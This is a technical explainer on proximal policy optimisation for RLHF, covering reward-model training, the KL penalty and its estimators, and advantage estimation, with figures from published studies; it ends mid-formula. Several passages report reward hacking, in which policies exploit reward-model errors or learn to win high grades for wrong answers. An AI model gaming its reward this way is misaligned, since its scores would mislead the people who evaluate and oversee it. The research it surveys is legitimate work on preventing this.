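# Proximal policy optimisation for aligning language models with learned reward models

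## How a language model is trained against a learned reward model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. It gives a program numerical rewards for the outcomes of its actions and makes well-rewarded actions more likely, while limiting how much the program changes in each round. John Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017, and it soon succeeded in games, including Dota 2, which the OpenAI Five system mastered. From 2019, OpenAI researchers used PPO to train language models on human preferences, and it became the standard method for this with InstructGPT in 2022.

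Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks whose goal is hard to define, such as writing a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but where a person who sees two responses can usually say which is better. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains a language model to imitate example responses. A second network, the reward model, then learns from human comparisons to score any response, and PPO trains the SFT model to write responses that score highly. Because the score only approximates human judgement, too much optimisation makes it keep rising while people find the text worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Many of the techniques used with PPO exist to prevent this or to keep training from failing altogether.

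*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how training for mathematics and reasoning has since moved towards algorithms that drop one of PPO's networks and towards verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Findings from that setting may not apply to learned reward models, whose scores are a matter of degree and can be wrong.

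### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning divides a task into states, actions and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In Shen and colleagues' formulation, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

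Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model has generated "The capital is". The state is the prompt followed by this text. If the model samples "Paris", the next state is always the same text with "Paris" appended. The transition is therefore deterministic, unlike in robotics, where a robot that tries to step forward may slip. After the prompt is chosen, the only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The episode ends when the model samples a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

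Training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible episodes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 48-token summary is one of about 10²²⁵ possible sequences.

The reward model scores complete responses, so a 48-token summary involves 48 decisions but receives only one score, at the last token. The algorithm has to work out which tokens contributed to that score. The return at a given token is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the response. Many applications of reinforcement learning shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. For language models γ is normally 1 because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the aim is to optimise the response as a whole. With γ = 1 and no reward other than the final score, every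 token in a response has the same return.

One can also treat the whole response as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, takes this view, with each episode consisting of one prompt, one response and one reward. PPO still updates the model token by token, and only the token-level view gives a reason to estimate how much reward an unfinished response is likely to earn.

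### The reward model and its loss

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Where the original layer produces one number per vocabulary token, the new one produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, start from the SFT model, add a randomly initialised output layer, and train on pairs in which a person preferred one response, y⁺, to another, y⁻. For each pair the loss is

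loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns a score difference into the probability that a labeler prefers y⁺. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training on many pairs raises the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected ones.

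The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Researchers therefore choose the zero point themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations.

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several separate updates. They therefore put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response only once.

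The InstructGPT researchers split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model can therefore predict a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler can and still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some of these errors reflect noise in human opinion, but others may be systematic, and a policy trained on the score for thousands of steps can learn to exploit them.

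### The four networks

PPO with a learned reward model keeps four networks in play. The table gives the arrangement that has become usual.

| Network | What it does | Starting weights | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes responses, token by token | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities from which the policy should not drift far | SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Gives a complete response one score | SFT model with a new output layer, after training on comparisons | No |
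| Critic | Predicts from a partial response the total reward still to come | Reward model | Yes |

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because they share an architecture and often their initial weights. The reward model scores a finished text, whereas the critic predicts, from a partial text, the average result if the current policy continues it. The correct prediction changes as the policy changes, so the critic must keep training alongside the policy.

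This setup needs a lot of memory. The critic is another large network that must be trained, and Lambert gives the memory saved by omitting it as one reason simpler algorithms have become popular. The networks can differ in size, though. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic, and in preliminary experiments the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies.

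### The policy gradient and the baseline

Let J be the average return of the policy over prompts and responses. To improve the policy one moves its parameters θ along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. Nobody can sum over 10²²⁵ responses, but the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the sum into an average over samples:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ].

Here π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to token yₜ in state sₜ, Gₜ is the return from that token on, and E is the average over sampled responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the deterministic transition adds no term that depends on θ. Rewards from before token t drop out because the token cannot affect them. Each sampled token moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely, scaled by the return. This plain form of the method is the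 REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

It works on average and is very noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 4 and 5, every sampled token gets a strong push upwards, including the bad ones, and the good tokens gain only because their push is slightly stronger. The remedy is to subtract from the return a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the token drawn there. For any state s, the average contribution of the subtracted term is

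Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

where the sum runs over all tokens a. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So the expected gradient stays the same whatever baseline one picks.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the variance of the policy-gradient update without changing its average. For example, a policy might choose between two tokens, A with reward 5 and B with reward 4, and have one parameter, the log-odds of A. When the two tokens are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, the update is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 when the policy draws A and 4 × (−0.5) = −2.0 when it draws B. The average update, 0.25, favours A, but half of the draws produce a large step in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 4.5, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and (−0.5)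 × (−0.5) = 0.25 for B, so the average is still 0.25 and the variance is zero. In real text, some variance always remains because the tokens that follow are also random.

The baseline in the example was the average return from that state, which is the natural choice in general. Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Lambert lists the advantage as the weight with the lowest theoretical variance, if it can be computed accurately. But nobody knows the true average, so the critic has to estimate it. If the critic's prediction is used only as a baseline, a poor critic only adds variance. PPO usually also uses the predictions in generalised advantage estimation (GAE), where they replace part of the rewards still to come, so an error in the critic can push the update in a wrong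 direction.

### One training iteration

PPO alternates between generating text and learning from it. One iteration runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Such a response is a rollout. The program stores the probability that the policy gave each token and the critic's prediction at each position.
2. **Score.** The reward model processes each prompt with its finished response and outputs one number, which counts as the reward of the last token.
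3. **Add penalties.** The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. Wherever the policy gives a sampled token a higher probability than the reference model does, the program subtracts a small charge, the KL penalty, from that token's reward. Where the policy's probability is lower, the charge turns into a small bonus.
4. **Estimate advantages.** GAE combines the rewards with the critic's predictions into one advantage per token. The same calculation yields the target values for the critic.
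5. **Update policy and critic.** The program goes through the batch once or several times. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest, with a clip that removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far from where it stood at sampling. The critic takes steps that reduce the squared error between its predictions and their targets.

Then the program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new responses. Shen and colleagues point out that the rewards, penalties and advantages stay fixed during the updates of step 5, even though the policy is changing. Reusing a batch saves the computation needed to generate more text, but with every pass the responses become less representative of the current policy. The clip is needed because, from the second gradient step onward, the policy being updated is no longer the one that wrote the responses.

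Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, which makes 500 iterations. They split each batch into eight parts and went through it once, so the policy took about 4,000 gradient steps in all. In a run this short, if the critic needs 100 iterations to become useful, the policy spends a fifth of its training without a useful critic.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

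Ziegler and colleagues built the pipeline around a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the reward model learned to give the chosen one the highest score. For continuing a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation was harder. After 60,000 choices, the models were what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because checking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. The problem lay in what the labels measured rather than in PPO, since the researchers agreed with the labelers on only 46% of four-way summary choices, compared with 60% among themselves and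 25% by chance.

This version also collected new labels while the policy trained, and refitted the reward model 19 times so that it kept up with the policy's changing output. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with live collection to one trained on a fixed dataset 71% of the time. Live collection made no difference for the style tasks.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit summaries with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Instead of collecting comparisons live, they collected them in large batches and retrained between batches. They also trained and monitored their labelers closely. Agreement between labelers and researchers, now on choices between two summaries, reached 77%. They gave the critic its own network, started from the reward model, whereas in 2019 it had shared a network with the policy. In their test, separate networks reached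 a higher reward and kept early critic updates from damaging the policy, but used more memory.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of this preference is due to length, since the PPO models wrote longer summaries and labelers liked longer ones. Correcting for length lowers the preference for the PPO models by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons.

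With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000, while PPO used a further 31,000 prompts without labels. PPO made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so the researchers mixed ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's original data into each update. This variant, called PPO-ptx, recovered most of the loss with little change in labelers' preferences.

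The method became famous because labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations, so this result is weaker evidence for PPO than it seems. A better measure of the last two stages is the comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time. Even in that comparison, InstructGPT had the advantage of training that used ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, which the SFT model did not have. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their own study has the same limitation, because a fair supervised baseline would have required labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing demonstrations, which the researchers could not afford. These papers establish that comparisons, a reward model and PPO work well together, but they do not isolate what each detail of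 PPO contributes.

### Two open studies of the details

Researchers outside OpenAI found the results hard to reproduce, and two groups published their code along with tests of individual parts. Both groups trained against learned reward models.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, studied which of the many known tricks keep PPO stable when training dialogue models. Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese extension of Meta's LLaMA, after supervised fine-tuning on a million instruction examples. They trained the reward model on comparisons by professional annotators and initialised the critic with its weights. PPO ran on 8,000 harmlessness prompts and 20,000 helpfulness prompts, with 128 rollouts per batch and updates on 32 at a time. The critic's learning rate was 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about three times the policy's 5 × 10⁻⁷.

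To save computing time, they ran most comparisons on a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped once they had learned enough from the training curves. They state that they aimed for stability more than final quality, so their evidence is strong on which settings make a run collapse but weaker on which produce the best model. They also found that the reward model's accuracy nearly stopped improving after 200 training steps, yet PPO that started from the 200-step model did poorly, which shows that accuracy on pairs is not a sufficient test of a reward model.

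Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit summarisation work of 2020 from scratch. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated every run with four random seeds, which shows how much of a difference between results is due to chance. Their PPO settings closely follow the 2020 paper and are a good example of a typical configuration: one million rollouts in batches of 512, a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, no discounting (γ = 1), a GAE weight λ of 0.95, four passes over each batch, and a clipping range of 0.2. They used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for all three training stages.

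| Study | Policy parameters | Total rollouts | Rollouts per batch | Passes per batch | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774M | 2 million | 1,024 (style) or 512 (summaries) | 4 | Constant, or adjusted during training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B, 6.7B | 1 million | 512 or 256 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 256,000 | 512 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 1 million | 512 | 4 | 0.05 |

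Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers to compare the final summaries with the references. GPT-3.5 agreed with their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model 77% of the time and with the 2.8-billion-parameter one 73% of the time, but with the smallest only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. At the smallest size, a policy can therefore learn to score well on the reward model, as PPO trains it to do, and still lose in the evaluation, so the results for the two larger sizes deserve more trust.

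## The reward score and the KL penalty

PPO maximises a reward that combines the reward model's score, given at the last token, with the KL penalty, applied at every token. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

### The reward of each token

For a sampled token yₜ in state sₜ, the log-ratio compares the policy π with the reference model π_ref:

ℓₜ = log π(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ).

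It is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. A log-ratio of 0.2, for instance, means a probability 1.22 times as high. In Shen and colleagues' formulation, the rewards of a response with T tokens are

rₜ = −β ℓₜ for every token before the last, and
r_T = r(x, y) − β ℓ_T for the last.

Suppose that a four-token response has a score of 1.0, that β is 0.05 and that the log-ratios are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1.

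| Token | Log-ratio | Penalty term | Score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.005 | | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.02 | | −0.02 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Without the KL penalty, all four returns would be 1.0. With it, each token's return includes the penalties on that token and all later tokens. If a token leads the response towards text to which the reference model assigns low probability, the penalties on that text therefore also reduce the token's return.

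The log-ratios are small, and noise can exceed them. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token would get a slightly different probability each time the network processed it, making the penalty unreliable.

Averaged over the responses that the policy writes, the sum of the log-ratios is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

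KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ].

The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Its value changes when the two models swap places, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the per-token penalties as an estimate of this divergence, so the objective of PPO with these rewards is to maximise the average score minus β times the divergence.

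### The optimal policy and the choice of β

This penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

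E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(score/β). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses.

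The usual values of β are so small that minor differences in reward greatly change the odds of one response over another. When one response scores 1 point more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between them by e^(1/β). Under the reward model's loss, a 1-point gap corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, or odds of 2.7 to 1. The optimal policy would multiply the reference odds by the same 2.7 if β were 1, but with β = 0.05 it multiplies them by e²⁰, or about 485 million. At that value of β, even a gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference, multiplies the odds by 7.4.

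If the policy always wrote one particular response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, its KL divergence from the reference model would be log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.69 points, so the change would improve the objective if that response scored more than 0.69 points above the reference model's average. The exact optimum is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the reward model. PPO runs of a few thousand gradient steps probably stop well short of that optimum, in which case β mostly determines how strongly the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model during training.

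The score and β affect the solution π* only through their ratio. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. In Huang and colleagues' evaluation, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Relative to the spread of scores, the same β of 0.05 therefore gave a penalty about 30% weaker for the larger model. Rescaling the scores during training also changes the relative strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to all scores has no effect on π*, because the constant also appears in Z and cancels.

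However, the formula does not fully predict what training produces. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, i rounds of this lead to the same optimum as a single run with β/i. The researchers trained on Reddit summaries with a learned reward model and a critic-free method, and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the policy trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the policy trained with a fixed reference model, and no value of β closed the gap. The researchers attribute the difference to the optimisation path, since the resets seem to lead to regions where the reward model is more accurate.

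### Estimating the divergence from samples

Programs estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. John Schulman described three estimators in a blog post, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examine what happens when programs use them in training. For a token with log-ratio ℓ, the estimators are

k1 = ℓ,  k2 = ½ ℓ²,  k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ.

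The per-token reward above uses k1. Its average over many samples equals the divergence, but single values vary widely and can be negative, although the divergence never is. k3 adds e^(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This term averages zero because e^(−ℓ) is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, and that ratio averages 1 over the policy's samples. k3 therefore has the same average as k1, but it is never negative and usually varies less. The average of k2 does not exactly equal the divergence, but the error is small when the two models are similar.

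For the four-token response, k1 adds up to 0.6, k2 to 0.11 and k3 to 0.099. The large gap between k1 and the other two is sampling noise, which only averaging over many responses removes. In Tang and Munos's simulations, which had 100 possible outcomes, k2 was more accurate than k1 with few samples and less accurate with many, because more samples don't reduce its bias. k3 was more accurate than k1 overall.

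### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. GRPO, a critic-free method popular for reasoning models, adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. Shen and colleagues regard the two as the same regularisation applied at different points, but Tang and Munos show that the choice can change what training optimises.

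A change in the policy's parameters affects the divergence in two ways. It changes the probabilities inside the estimate, and it changes which responses the policy samples. For an estimator k with the correct average, the full gradient has a term for each:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

A KL estimate k in the loss supplies only E[∇k], and one in the reward supplies only E[k ∇log π]. For k1, E[∇k] equals E[∇log π], which is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged, so E[k ∇log π] is the whole gradient. Using k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct penalty, while using it in the loss adds noise and, on average, no penalty.

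An example where the response is one token, either A or B, shows how far the combinations differ. Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the policy has drifted to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A. The true gradient of the divergence is then 0.22. Training moves the parameter against this gradient, so a positive value lowers the probability of A and brings the policy back towards the reference model.

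Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places in full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using no critic and β from 0.05 to 1. The table shows their results beside the average gradients in the two-token example.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the example | Effect on the policy | Shah and colleagues' runs |
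|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.22 | Correct pull back | Stable, best accuracy of the four |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Noise only | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | Pushes the policy further away | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | Pull back, for a different divergence | Stable, lower accuracy |
| k2 in the loss | 0.22 | Correct pull back | Not tested |

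The example also shows why k3 works so badly in the reward. The policy now produces B less often than the reference model does, yet k3 gives B a penalty of 0.58 and A a penalty of only 0.095. Training therefore makes B even rarer. With k1, B instead gets a bonus of 0.92, which pushes its probability back up towards the reference.

GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss, which yields the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) rather than KL(π ‖ π_ref). This reversed divergence mainly penalises a policy for giving too little probability to text that the reference model would write. Tang and Munos show that it also changes the optimal policy. The probability of a response becomes β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1, instead of being proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

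For responses longer than one token, k2 in the loss is only partly correct. It accounts for the divergence at each token but omits how that token affects the divergence at later ones. A penalty in the reward accounts for both, because each token's return includes the penalties on later tokens.

It is less clear how much this affects accuracy. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. The average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Tang and Munos, who also used verifiable rewards, saw hardly any difference between k3 in the loss and a correct gradient when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.001. They compared training reward at equal divergence, whereas Shah and colleagues compared accuracy on test questions. Tang and Munos suggest that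 they saw so little difference because the policy had stayed close to the reference model, where both versions of the divergence are nearly equal. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the smaller model started far from its target. In that case the correct gradient reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss barely did.

Neither study used PPO with a learned reward model, but the derivation does not depend on where the reward comes from. According to Shah and colleagues, the early RLHF work, including InstructGPT, used k1 in the reward, the combination that turned out to be correct. In PPO, however, the penalty reaches the policy through the critic, which must predict future penalties as well as the score, so an inaccurate critic also distorts the penalty. The derivation also assumes that the current policy wrote the responses, which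 stops being true after the first update on a batch. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that even the gradient of k2 is then biased, though generally less so than those of k1 and k3. Nevertheless, Shah and colleagues' run with k1 in the reward stayed stable with four updates per batch.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that PPO handles the penalty in an ad hoc way, and derive an algorithm from the penalised objective itself. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, it optimised that objective about as well as PPO, and its responses consistently did better than PPO's when a language model was used to judge them. They also prove that their method is equivalent to a version of PPO in a specific sense, which suggests that PPO's usual way of handling the penalty is less arbitrary than its ad hoc origins imply.

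### Adaptive and fixed coefficients

Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose a target for the divergence instead of a value for β. After each batch, the program measured the divergence and adjusted the coefficient:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ),  new β = β · (1 + 0.1 e).

The clip keeps the error term e between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the KL divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5, so the clip reduces it to 0.2 and the penalty coefficient β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays at 15 nats, β doubles after 35 batches. When the divergence falls below the target, β shrinks.

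With this controller, researchers decide how far the policy may drift, and the program finds the necessary penalty coefficient, β. Researchers do not have to adjust for the reward model's scale, because larger scores lead to a larger β. However, the objective changes during training, so a response with the same score and log-ratios receives a different total reward early and late in the run, and the critic has to adapt to these changes.

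OpenAI's later studies and Huang and colleagues' reproduction kept β fixed, at 0.02 or 0.05. A fixed coefficient keeps the objective constant while the KL divergence can vary, so the divergence is a useful warning sign. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring it together with response length and perplexity (how uncertain the model is about each next token). They found that the reward score and the training loss looked normal even in runs whose responses had become worse.

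### How much the penalty matters

Researchers disagree about whether PPO needs the penalty. Anthropic's researchers used a coefficient of only 0.001 to train a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022 and, according to Zheng and colleagues, found that the penalty had no significant effect. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical to stability at a coefficient of 0.05.

Their unmodified PPO suffered from what they call pattern collapse. The policy found kinds of response that earned unusually high scores, and its responses became longer and more uniform, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged them to be better. Limiting the size of rewards or advantages delayed the problem, but divergence from the SFT model and response length still rose in longer runs. Of the constraints on the policy that they compared, only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus kept training stable for long. With the KL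 penalty, responses improved clearly while divergence stayed close to zero. Larger KL coefficients consistently gave lower scores and less drift.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A drift of 20 nats lowers the reward by 1 point at a coefficient of 0.05 but by only 0.02 points at 0.001, so a penalty of Anthropic's size should have little effect. One likely reason Anthropic's training worked with almost no penalty is that Anthropic updated its reward model about once a week with fresh human comparisons, which would correct some of the errors that a policy had begun to exploit. Zheng and colleagues trained against a fixed reward model, so only the penalty limited such exploitation.

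More recent experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 models without a critic, once with a learned reward model for general instructions and once with an automatic check of answers and format on school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 nano judged the instruction-following responses against reference responses.

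| Reward | Model size | Result without a penalty | Result with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model (win rate) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Automatic check (accuracy) | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped at every size with the learned reward model but did not help with the automatic check. When a small language model graded the mathematics answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to get high grades for wrong answers, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, whereas with a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%. These results are consistent with the decision by several recent reasoning projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, to drop the penalty for verifiable rewards, but they are a reason to keep it for learned ones. Ackermann and colleagues' own method, which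 discourages large gradients and uses no reference model, did better than the penalty in every row of the table.

The entropy bonus that Zheng and colleagues compared with the KL penalty also works without a reference model. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and the bonus rewards a more even spread, so that the policy does not settle on a few patterns. One can split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a second part:

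−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · entropy of π + β · E[ log π_ref(y | x) ].

The second part rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. An entropy bonus alone doesn't include this reward, so a policy could maximise the bonus by choosing tokens at random. Zheng and colleagues had to clip the bonus to prevent this, and changing the clipping threshold by 10% made training fail. Even with a working threshold, they saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty and recommended the penalty.

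### Responses without an end-of-text token

A response can also reach the length limit before the policy samples the end-of-text token. The reward model's score is then not meaningful, because the model produces a number at every position but training adjusts only the one at the end-of-text token. In a response that Huang and colleagues examined, the numbers for the first words ranged from about −4 to −7, while the end-of-text token received 0.65. The numbers at other positions were almost always negative for all their policies and reward models. If a program read the score from the last word of an unfinished response, it would train the policy on a number that was never fitted to human comparisons.

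In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the policy always samples 53 tokens, and the program discards everything after the first end-of-text token. If there is no such token, the response receives a fixed score of −1, whatever its content. Huang and colleagues infer that Stiennon and colleagues used the same rule, because the original model's summaries always ended within the limit and Ziegler and colleagues had used a similar rule. The rule also trains the policy to keep its summaries short enough to end within the limit.

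The zero point of the scores determines how strongly a score of −1 discourages unfinished responses, although it does not affect the optimal policy when every response has a valid score. Human-written references average zero here, so −1 is worse than a typical reference. But if a policy's finished responses mostly scored below −1, it would get a higher reward by never finishing. One response from a 1-billion-parameter SFT model, for example, scored −3.4 with the largest reward model.

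The rule works only if the policy sometimes samples the end-of-text token. Many programs also use this token to pad short examples to a common length, and ignore padding during supervised fine-tuning. The model then never learns to stop, and PPO starts from a policy that nearly always receives −1. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

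## Generalised advantage estimation

Once every token has a reward, PPO estimates each token's advantage using generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the observed rewards with the critic's predictions. Other researchers had proposed the formula earlier, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed it more generally in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and used it to train simulated robots to walk. GAE's main setting is λ, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the estimate counts all the rewards that followed a token, while at λ = 0 it counts only the token's own reward and uses the critic's prediction for the rest.

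### From one-step errors to a weighted average

Let V(sₜ) be the critic's prediction in state sₜ. After the policy adds a token, the critic makes a new prediction for the longer text. The one-step prediction error compares the two:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

V is zero after the last token, and the discount factor γ is 1 for text. A positive error means the response looks more promising after the token than before it.

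In the four-token example, the rewards including the KL penalty were −0.01, 0.005, −0.02 and 0.995. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 before each token in turn. The first prediction error is −0.01 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.09, and the others are −0.195, 0.38 and 0.195.

The one-step error is already an estimate of the advantage, but it uses only one observed reward. A longer estimate counts k observed rewards before it turns to the critic:

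Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ) = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁.

The second equality holds because the intermediate predictions cancel. For the first token, the estimates over one, two, three and four steps are 0.09, −0.105, 0.275 and 0.47. The four-step estimate is the token's return, 0.97, minus the critic's first prediction, 0.5.

These four numbers do not even agree on whether the token was good. GAE averages them, and each further step gets λ times the weight of the one before. The full return takes whatever weight remains. For a token with D tokens left, counting itself, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives the formula as

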